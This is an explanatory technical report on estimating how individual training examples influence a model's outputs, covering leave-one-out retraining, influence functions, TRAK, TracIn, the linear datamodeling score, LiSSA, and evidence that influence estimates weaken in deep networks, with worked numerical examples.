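# Estimating the influence of training examples on a model: influence functions, TRAK, LoGra and TracIn

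## What is a training example's influence, and why is it estimated instead of measured?

Training-data attribution scores each example in a machine-learning model's training set for its effect on a chosen output of that model. The output might be a translation, a wrong answer to a factual question, or an image classifier's label for a photograph. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to trace a model's facts to their sources, and to decide what to leave out of the next training set. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians wanted to know which single data point was distorting their fitted line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reproduces an example in which one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2 rotates the least-squares line by almost 90 degrees, although the other points lie along y = 2x. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via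 Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this kind of analysis to deep learning, using the training data to explain why a system made a particular prediction.

A training example's influence on a model's output is its causal effect, meaning how the output would have differed if the example had been missing. This is harder to find than matching text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text search tool called OLMoTrace, which finds stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training corpus. That works well for memorised text. But the same work also reports an English-to-Chinese translation of a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog, for which a gradient-based method picked out bilingual text about a singer's career. The two passages have no sentence in common, but the singer's biography might have helped the model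 learn to translate.

### What training does

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network does on an example z. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so the loss is low when that probability is high. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is a vector with one entry per parameter, equal to the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter changes.

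Training repeats one small operation, the gradient descent step. The training program takes an example (in practice a small batch of them), computes the gradient, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and much of the engineering in this field is meant to avoid building the full matrix.

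### Leaving one example out

The query is the test example or output under study. The most direct definition of a training example z's influence on the query is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference on the query between a model trained on all the data and one trained without z.

leave-one-out effect of z = (query loss after training without z) − (query loss after training with z)

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always outputs it. The loss on an example is the squared distance from θ to that example, and the training examples are 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is their mean, 5, so the loss on the query 3 is 4. Without the 2, the mean rises to 6.5 and the loss to 12.25, so the 2 has a leave-one-out effect of 8.25. The same calculation gives 2.25 for the 4. Without the 9, the mean falls to 3 and the loss to 0, so the 9 has an effect of −4, which means that including it raised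 the loss on this query.

Throughout this report, as in that example, a positive score means that training on an example lowered the loss on the query, and a negative score means that it raised it. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. Not all papers use this sign convention. Koh and Liang report how the test loss changes when a training example gets more weight, so a positive number in their paper marks a harmful example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, discuss this difference in a footnote. Scores from papers with the opposite convention appear below with the sign reversed.

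Retraining is almost instant with three numbers. In general, n examples require n + 1 complete training runs, and few organisations can afford even one for a large language model. Sindlinger and colleagues call one retraining per example infeasible at that scale.

Randomness increases the number of training runs needed. Training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different losses on the same query. Removing one document out of millions usually shifts the loss by much less than that, and the only remedy is to repeat the comparison and average the results. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, an estimate with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models per example, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) checked 50 single removals on GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019. For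 each of 50 random seeds, the experiment trained one model on the full data and 50 models with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Doing the same for every example in a training set of a million would take about fifty million runs.

Retraining takes less compute if one trains many models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compares the average query loss of the models trained on it with the average of those trained without it. Every run then provides information about every example. But *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that such sampling methods need thousands or tens of thousands of models, so most work on attribution estimates the effect from one or a few trained models.

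### Groups, and single runs

Sometimes one also wants to know the effect of removing a group of examples, which can differ from the sum of their leave-one-out effects. If the 2 and the 4 are both removed from the earlier numbers 2, 4 and 9, only the 9 remains and the loss on the query rises by 32, to 36. The separate effects of removing the 2 and the 4 add up to only 10.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern for real data, where a coherent group of examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

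In the extreme case of duplicates, two documents in a corpus state the same fact, and either would be enough to teach it. Deleting one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but deleting both prevents the model from learning the fact. Web text is full of near copies, so this is a realistic concern. Pruthi and colleagues make it their main argument against leave-one-out as a target, and Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects and sensitivity to random seeds among the reasons researchers increasingly question this target.

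Pruthi and colleagues propose a different quantity, which involves no hypothetical retraining. For a training example z, it is the total drop in the query's loss over the steps of the actual training run that used z, measured from just before each step to just after. If every step uses a single example, these totals, summed over the whole training set, equal exactly the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. If the training set contains two copies of a document, each is credited with the drops on its own steps.

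This measure of influence applies only to one training run. If the data contains two copies of an example, the one that comes first may get most of the credit for reducing the loss. If the data were reshuffled so that the other copy came first, that copy would get the credit instead. A drop in loss also counts in full even when later examples would have produced it anyway. Real training uses batches, and Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to divide a step's exact drop among the examples in a batch.

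So deciding whether to delete a document, deciding whether to drop a whole website, and reconstructing how a particular model came to be each call for a different number. When two attribution methods disagree, one of them may be wrong, or they may be estimating different things.

### One approximation in three places

Nearly all the estimates that take little compute use the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a function near a point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. For example, the function x² has value 9 and slope 6 at x = 3. The approximation gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61, and 15 at x = 4, where the true value is 16. It is very accurate for small moves and gets worse as the moves grow. The main families of methods differ in which function they approximate and which move must be small for the approximation to be accurate.

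Influence functions, Koh and Liang's method, treat the trained parameters as a function of the weight that an example carries in the training loss. Removing the example sets its weight to zero. Instead of retraining, the method uses the Hessian to calculate how fast the trained parameters would shift if the weight changed very slightly, extrapolates linearly to zero weight, and converts the shift in parameters into a change in the query's loss. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, this gives estimated effects of 4, 1.33 and −5.33, where retraining gave 8.25, 2.25 and −4. The order and signs are right but the sizes are inaccurate, as one would expect when removing one example out of three, which is a large change. In a training set of n examples, the weight changes by only 1/n, so removing one is a small change when n is large. The main weakness is then the method's other assumptions, above all that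 training reached a minimum of the loss.

TRAK, a method by Park and colleagues, approximates the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula for simple models of this kind. The approximation requires the retrained network to be close to the original trained network. The two can be far apart when a deep network is retrained from random parameters, so experiments have to test whether the linear model is useful.

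TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, uses Taylor's formula to approximate how a single training step changes the query's loss. The step is −η times the gradient on the training example, so the estimated drop in the query's loss is η times the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient. Because steps are short, this is the safest of the three uses of Taylor's formula on its own, but it doesn't account for how a change at one step alters all the steps after it.

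### Grading the scores

Because measuring the true effects takes too much compute, it is not obvious how to tell a good estimate from a bad one. Looking at the top-scoring examples is a useful sanity check, but Park and colleagues warn that it is subjective and often misleading, since two images can look alike to a person even when training on one has little effect on the model's output for the other. Estimates can also be compared with leave-one-out retraining on a small model, but seed noise makes that comparison unreliable. In the experiments in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), every method tested agreed much less well with retraining when just one example was removed than when larger random portions of the data were removed. Since agreement dropped for every method, the results suggest that much of the problem is in the measurement.

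Park and colleagues therefore proposed a test that removes a lot of data at a time, the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It has since become the standard metric. The recipe, for one query:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, for instance half of it.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
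4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between recorded and predicted outputs, which is 1 if they put the subsets in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

A method's LDS is the average over many queries. If helpful examples get positive scores, the output must be a quantity that rises as the loss falls, such as the probability of the right answer.

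For example, three training examples a, b and c might have scores of 3, 1 and −1. Adding the scores gives predictions of 4, 2 and 0 for the subsets ab, ac and bc. Models retrained on those subsets might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 to the right answer.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| a, c | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
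| b, c | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The scores rank the best subset correctly but swap the other two, so the ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences sum to 2, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6·2/(3·(3² − 1)) = 0.5.

A method could multiply all its scores by a thousand and keep the same LDS, so, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) points out, a high LDS is no evidence that the predicted changes have the right magnitude. Testing on random subsets also favours methods that are roughly right about most examples. Each prediction sums the scores of half the training set, so a method can misjudge the one document a user cares about with very little effect on its LDS.

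Adding up scores assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Park and colleagues note that for influence functions, this assumption is the same as the first-order Taylor approximation in the examples' weights. In the small case above, the error came from the scores and not from adding them, since scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0 would have reproduced all three outcomes exactly. Heidari and colleagues give a case where no scores can rank the subsets correctly. There are four groups of training data, and the model succeeds only if it gets at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Among the subsets of two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4} fail and the other four succeed. Together, the two failing pairs contain the same four groups as the succeeding pairs {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Their scores therefore add up to the same total, so the two failing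 pairs can't both rank below both of these succeeding pairs. The fair division gives every group a score of 1/4, so the prediction for every pair is 1/2 and the LDS is undefined, even though the scores are exactly right as averages.

Heidari and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by summing one score per group. Their experiment used eight groups of training data for a small network that learned to chain arithmetic relations. A predictor that allowed for interactions between groups ranked unseen subsets with a correlation of 0.738. When they reduced the same predictor to one score per group and summed the scores, the correlation fell to 0.386. They built the task to contain strong interactions, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary text, but it does show that a low LDS can result from using only one number per example.

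The test also requires a lot of compute. Park and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 500 retrained models, which in practice limits it to small networks. Seed noise is still a problem too, though a milder one. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the noise divides the true Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the output variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and R is the number of retrainings averaged per subset. The rank correlation shrinks in much the same way.

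Vary and colleagues found a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the usual five retrainings per subset, a perfect method would reach an LDS of only about 0.77. For the language model GPT-2 on a small Wikipedia corpus, λ was 0.39 and a perfect method would reach about 0.96. An LDS of 0.5 is therefore a better result on the photographs than on the text. By estimating the seed noise and correcting for it, they reproduced the usual five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings, but the test is still far from feasible for the largest models.

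## How do influence functions predict the effect of removing an example?

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how badly a few wrong or unusual observations can distort an estimate. Statisticians in that field used the jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn and uses the spread of the results as a margin of error. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972) proposed lowering each observation's weight very slightly instead and calculating how fast the estimate changes, which is a derivative and doesn't require recomputing the estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the same kind of derivative to study how robust different estimators are.

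For linear regression, the effect of deleting one observation can be computed exactly from the original fit, without a derivative. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) used a formula for the resulting change in the fitted coefficients. The formula depends on the observation's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the point's own data. The exact change equals the first-order estimate divided by (1 − leverage), so the estimate is nearly right for an ordinary point and much too small for one with high leverage.

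Cook then combined leverage with the residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value, in a single measure of influence. In a data set on employment from 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest residual (in units of its standard error), but removing 1951 would change the fit most.

Cook and Weisberg (1982), in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, gave the derivative for more general models. Koh and Liang extended that result to the loss on a query and found ways to compute it for thousands of parameters. For comparison, they mention a data set from the earlier literature with 24 observations and 10 parameters.

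### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Let θ̂(ε) be the new minimiser. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R(θ), so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives the optimality condition

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

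The unknown here is how far the minimum has moved, Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂. For small ε this is a short distance, so a first-order Taylor approximation around θ̂ can replace both gradients:

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0

H is the Hessian of the average training loss at θ̂, and ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone. The first term is zero, because θ̂ was a minimum of R. The last term is a product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it is negligible beside the others. Solving what remains for Δ gives

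Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

With ε = −1/n, the predicted shift in the parameters when z is removed is (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with that shift:

influence score of z on q = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

As before, a positive score marks a helpful example. (Koh and Liang leave out the 1/n in their definition and put it back when they compare the result with retraining.)

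The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, since otherwise the first term would not vanish. It also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, so that H exists, and strictly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang use convexity to guarantee that the loss curves upwards in every direction and H therefore has an inverse. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted input features and turns the total into a probability, meets these conditions if training includes a penalty on large parameters. Neural networks generally don't, because their loss can be flat in some directions, so that H has no inverse, or curve downwards in others, so that H⁻¹ reverses the predicted shift in those directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal.

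Influence scores can still be used to compare training examples if training stops slightly short of the minimum. Koh and Liang consider a model with some leftover gradient g and estimate the step it would take towards the new minimum after an example z gets extra weight. To first order, this step is the sum of −H⁻¹g, which is the same whichever example gets the weight, and the influence term for z.

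### What the inverse Hessian does

Without H⁻¹, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, which is large when gradient steps on the training example and the query would change the parameters in similar ways. The inverse Hessian adjusts for how much the loss on the other training points would rise if the parameters moved that way, which Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of those points.

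Suppose a spam filter has one parameter for a common word and another for a rare one. The training loss might have a curvature of 1 for the common word's parameter and 0.01 for the rare word's, because changing the rare word's parameter affects only the few emails that contain it. If the gradient is the same size for both parameters, it then moves the rare word's parameter 100 times as far.

Koh and Liang built a case of this kind from hospital records. They trained logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 3 who had and 1 who had not. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children's scores were 30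 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned scored strongly positive and the other three strongly negative. Looking at the model's parameters would not have revealed the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

High-loss examples also tend to get large scores, because their own gradients are large. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.01 if the model gives the correct label 99%, and 0.9 if it gives the correct label only 10%. If two such examples are otherwise alike, the badly predicted one has scores 90 times as large for any query. So outliers and mislabelled examples often have the largest scores.

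Koh and Liang tested whether both parts of the formula matter by leaving out each in turn. Their model distinguished 1s from 7s among handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the query was a 7. Without the factor for training loss, many images that should have scored near zero got large scores. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative, and only the labels decide the sign. With the full formula, many of the training 7s appeared harmful.

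### A worked example

For example, a model with one parameter θ might be trained on the examples 1, 2 and 6, where the loss on an example x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)². The total training loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. At that θ, the loss on the query, 4, is ½.

The gradient on an example x is θ − x, and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The formula predicts that removing it shifts the mean by (1/3)·(−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The query's gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so the predicted change in its loss is (−1)·(−1) = 1. The mean of the remaining examples, 1 and 2, is actually 1.5, so the query's loss rises from 0.5 to 3.125, an increase of 2.625.

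| Example removed | Gradient at θ = 3 | Predicted mean | True mean | Influence score | True effect on query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.67 | 4 | −0.67 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.5 | −0.33 | −0.375 |
| 6 | −3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.625 |

As with the numbers 2, 4 and 9 earlier, only the sizes are wrong, and the error is largest for the 6. The three scores add up to zero, as they do for any query, because the training gradients cancel at a minimum. Shrinking every example's weight by the same proportion therefore leaves the fit unchanged. An influence score thus measures an example's contribution relative to the rest of the data, unlike the totals that Pruthi and colleagues define over a training run.

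For the 6, the prediction is too low by 1.625, for two reasons. First, the formula uses the curvature of the loss on all three examples, but only two remain after the 6 is removed. It therefore predicts that the mean moves by 1, but the mean moves by 1.5, which accounts for 0.5 of the error. Second, the chain rule treats the query's loss as a straight line, but it is a parabola. With the correct shift of 1.5, the loss would rise by 1.5 along the straight line, but it rises by 2.625 on the parabola. This accounts for the other 1.125.

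A full Newton step removes the error in the shift. Newton's method fits a parabola to the loss at the current point and jumps to the parabola's lowest point. At θ = 3, the loss on the remaining examples, 1 and 2, has a total gradient of 2 + 1 = 3 and a total curvature of 2, so the step is −3/2 and lands on 1.5. One step is exact when the loss is quadratic, because the fitted parabola is then the loss itself.

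Both errors become tiny when the example is a small part of the data. If each value appears 100 times, there are 300 examples and the mean is still 3. Influence functions predict that removing one copy of the 6 will raise the query's loss by 0.0100, and the true rise is 0.0101. Removing all hundred copies makes the errors large again, because their scores add up to a predicted rise of 1, while the true rise is still 2.625.

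### Many parameters and few examples

Errors can be large even with a large training set if the model also has many parameters. In the example, the 6 has a leverage of 1/3, and dividing the predicted shift of −1 by (1 − 1/3) gives the correct −1.5. This division is the correction in the old linear regression formula. In a regression model without a penalty on its parameters, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. When there are almost as many parameters as examples, leaving out the correction makes the estimated shifts far too small.

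Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the correction for logistic regression and similar models. They divide each example's predicted shift by (1 − leverage), which takes little extra computation, and still add up the results to predict the effect of removing a group. They tested this on five binary classification tasks, including spam detection with 4,137 emails and 3,294 word features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, chosen at random or by similarity, and refitted the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects on every task, while the rescaled scores were close to the true values.

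As expected, on film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were plenty of reviews, and the ordinary scores got worse as the sample shrank. A strong penalty on large parameters also closed the gap between them, since most of the curvature then came from the penalty, which doesn't change when examples are removed.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) derived the size of the errors for a simple case, logistic regression on random Gaussian features with n examples and d parameters, where n is much larger than d². When one random example is removed, the error in the parameters is typically on the order of d/n² for a Newton step and d^1.5/n² for an influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters, the influence function's error is about ten times as large as the Newton step's. The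 true shift is on the order of √d/n, so the influence function is off by a fraction of roughly d/n, which is again the average leverage.

Newton steps are nevertheless rarely used in practice, because they require inverting a different Hessian for each group of examples removed. Influence functions use the same inverse for every group.

### Avoiding the inverse

Inverting the Hessian even once takes too much compute and memory for a large model. With p parameters and n examples, building the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ more. For a million parameters, p³ is 10¹⁸, and the Hessian would take up four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

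The formula uses H⁻¹ only in the product s = H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂), so Koh and Liang solve Hs = ∇L(q, θ̂) for s instead of computing H⁻¹. The vector s depends on the query and not on the training example. Each training example's score is the dot product of s with that example's gradient, divided by n.

Both of their methods for finding s use Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. In 1994, Barak Pearlmutter showed how to compute Hv exactly without building H. For a single example, this takes about as long as computing a gradient. Current software computes Hv by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the resulting single number with respect to the parameters.

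The conjugate gradient method solves the equation by minimising the function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, where v = ∇L(q, θ̂). The minimum is where Ht = v, which means t = s. Each iteration improves t using one product with H. An exact answer takes p iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The drawback is that every iteration has to go through all n examples, because H averages over the whole training set.

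Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had a quicker way, called LiSSA, which they designed for training models with approximate Newton steps. It starts from a series for the inverse:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + (I − H)³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. If H is the number 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, or 1/0.5. If H is 3, the terms are 1, −2, 4, −8, …, and the series doesn't converge. The series converges when the curvature is between 0 and 1 in every direction, which one can arrange by scaling down the loss.

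To apply the series to a vector v, LiSSA starts with s₀ = v and repeats

sⱼ = v + (I − Hⱼ)sⱼ₋₁

where Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. A single example gives a noisy picture of H, but it is right on average, so the estimate is also right on average once there are enough steps. The procedure runs for t steps, and averaging r separate runs reduces the noise.

The series converges slowly when curvature is low. When H is 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but the first 100 terms sum to only about 63, and it takes about 500 terms to get past 99. In the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, the number of steps needed is about 2κ ln(4κ), where κ is the largest curvature of any single example's loss divided by the smallest curvature of the loss as a whole. For κ = 100, this is about 1,200 steps. In theory, the number of repeats must also grow with κ², although in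 their experiments a small number, often one, was enough.

The original version of LiSSA covered only models such as logistic regression, where multiplying by one example's Hessian is especially easy. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's Hessian-vector products to extend it to neural networks. The table gives rough operation counts, leaving out constant factors, for the logistic regression model in their main test. The model had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, and LiSSA ran ten times for 5,000 steps each.

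| Method | Operations | For this model |
|---|---|---|
| Build and invert H | np² + p³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Conjugate gradients, per iteration | np | 4.3 × 10⁸ |
| LiSSA, complete | rtp | 3.9 × 10⁸ |

The whole LiSSA estimate thus takes slightly less computation than one iteration of conjugate gradients. With either method, computing the gradients of all the training examples takes another np operations.

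Each new query needs its own s, which can take hours to compute for deep networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that with enough queries, it may be quicker to retrain many models once and reuse them. They also describe damping as hard to tune. If it is too small, the LiSSA estimate can diverge, and there is often no true answer to compare against. Damping also changes the result. A damping of 0.01 halves the predicted shift in a direction with curvature 0.01 but makes almost no difference in one with curvature 1. Methods for much larger models replace H with an approximation that is easier to invert.

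### Tests against retraining

The logistic regression model classified all ten MNIST digits. Koh and Liang picked a test image that it got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative. They removed each image on its own, retrained, and compared the change in the test image's loss with the prediction. The predicted and actual changes matched closely, both with conjugate gradients and with LiSSA. LiSSA used ten runs of 5,000 steps, for a total of 50,000 random draws, which is fewer than the number of training images. A single run was noisier but still found the most influential images. This model satisfies every assumption in the derivation, so the result mainly confirms that removing one example out of 55,000 is a small enough change for the approximation to be accurate.

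In a harder test, the researchers trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST training set. After 500,000 training steps, the network had not converged and its loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so they added a damping term of 0.01 to the Hessian. For the 100 training images with the largest scores, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

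That is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test favoured the method in two ways. Each retraining started from the already trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, so the network had little chance of ending up in a different minimum, as it might have from a random start. The 100 images tested were also chosen using the method's own scores, so the experiment could not reveal influential images that the method had missed.

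The method failed clearly on a support vector machine trained to tell 1s from 7s, where the scores greatly overestimated the effects of removal. A support vector machine is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how confidently the model gives the right answer. This loss falls in a straight line until s reaches 1 and is zero from then on, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore contains only the curvature of the penalty on large parameters and none from the data.

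Koh and Liang fixed this by rounding off the corner in the hinge loss, replacing it with t·log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), which approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks. They used the smoothed loss only to calculate influence and left the trained model unchanged. The correlation between the predicted and true effects was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1. Many neural networks contain units with the same kind of corner, so smoothing might help there too, but this experiment tested it only on a linear model.

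In a more practical test, Koh and Liang used influence to find wrong labels. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam data set and flipped a random 10% of the labels. They then ranked the emails by each one's influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the model would predict that email if it had never trained on it. Checking the emails in this order found more of the flipped labels than checking those with the highest training loss or checking at random, and it restored the model's accuracy on new emails sooner. The pattern held over 40 repetitions. Like the 1977 measure for linear regression, self-influence combines how badly an example fits with how much it can change the model. Loss alone can miss a mislabelled email that the model has learned to fit.

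The formula also covers changes to an example, since replacing z with an altered version is the same as removing one and adding the other. Koh and Liang used this to attack an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. The classifier was an Inception network with all but the top layer frozen, and they trained that layer on 1,800 images. They changed training images by amounts too small to see, in the direction that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. The model had correctly classified 591 test images. After retraining, altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of them (57%), altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. But the attack made up to 100 tiny changes, retraining the model and recalculating influence after each one, so each estimate only had to be accurate for a small change.

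All the models in these tests were very small. Even in the Inception experiment, the trained part was equivalent to a logistic regression. A billion-parameter language model has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest model whose scores Koh and Liang compared with retraining. Later tests found much weaker agreement between scores and retraining on some deeper networks.

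## What do influence functions measure in a deep network?

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that retraining would reach the same minimum, shifted slightly. All three assumptions usually fail in a deep network.

Developers often stop training early to save compute or avoid overfitting. If training then resumes, the parameters keep changing even if no example has been removed. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) observed this in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Two more passes through the full training set lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on another by 0.066. The effect of removing a single photograph would be hard to see next to such changes.

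The Hessian of a deep network also has many eigenvalues near zero and some negative ones. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one of a set of perpendicular directions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained image classifier whose lowest eigenvalue was about −5, while a reasonable damping term was around 0.0001. Adding 0.0001 to −5 leaves a negative number, so the predicted shift in that direction still has the wrong sign. A damping term above 5 would correct the sign, but it would also hide most of the differences in curvature between the flatter directions.

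Influence functions can still be used when the loss has negative curvature, as long as the Hessian is invertible. Schioppa and colleagues prove that, in this case, slightly changing an example's weight gives a new point with zero gradient near the old one, and the usual formula gives the direction towards it. If some eigenvalues are exactly zero, one can hold the parameters fixed in those directions. But retraining is not guaranteed to end at this nearby point.

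A large network has many minima, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. The model fits one training example when a + b = 2 and a second when a = 2, and the loss on each is half the squared error. Training on both examples leads to a = 2 and b = 0. Without the second example, gradient descent raises a and b equally and stops at a = 1 and b = 1. But if retraining starts from the trained values, 2 and 0, the parameters don't change, because they already fit the remaining example. The influence function also predicts no change, since the removed example has zero loss and therefore zero gradient, so its prediction is correct for retraining from the trained values but not for retraining from scratch.

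### Tests on deeper networks

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, because a network for it can be small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the network for 60,000 steps. To measure the true effect of removing a training example, they continued from the trained parameters for another 7,500 steps without it. The query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they compared predicted and true effects for the top sixth of the training examples.

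For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Correlations also fell considerably in networks with eight layers, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with LiSSA's estimate made only a small difference.

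They then tested larger networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using the 40 training images with the highest scores for each query. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and lists the networks roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
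| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, correlations fall as the networks get deeper. But weight decay doesn't always raise them, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. Each correlation comes from one query and 40 training images, so small differences between networks mean little.

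On the small convolutional network, the kind Koh and Liang had used, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. They also dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring training images with images around the 30th percentile. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 therefore came from a favourable case. On ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15 for both queries, but the true effect described above was so noisy that even perfect scores might have correlated poorly with it.

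Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. Their test was narrower in that they retrained only the top layer after each removal. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that correlations fell sharply in larger networks, so they mainly dispute the cause of the drop.

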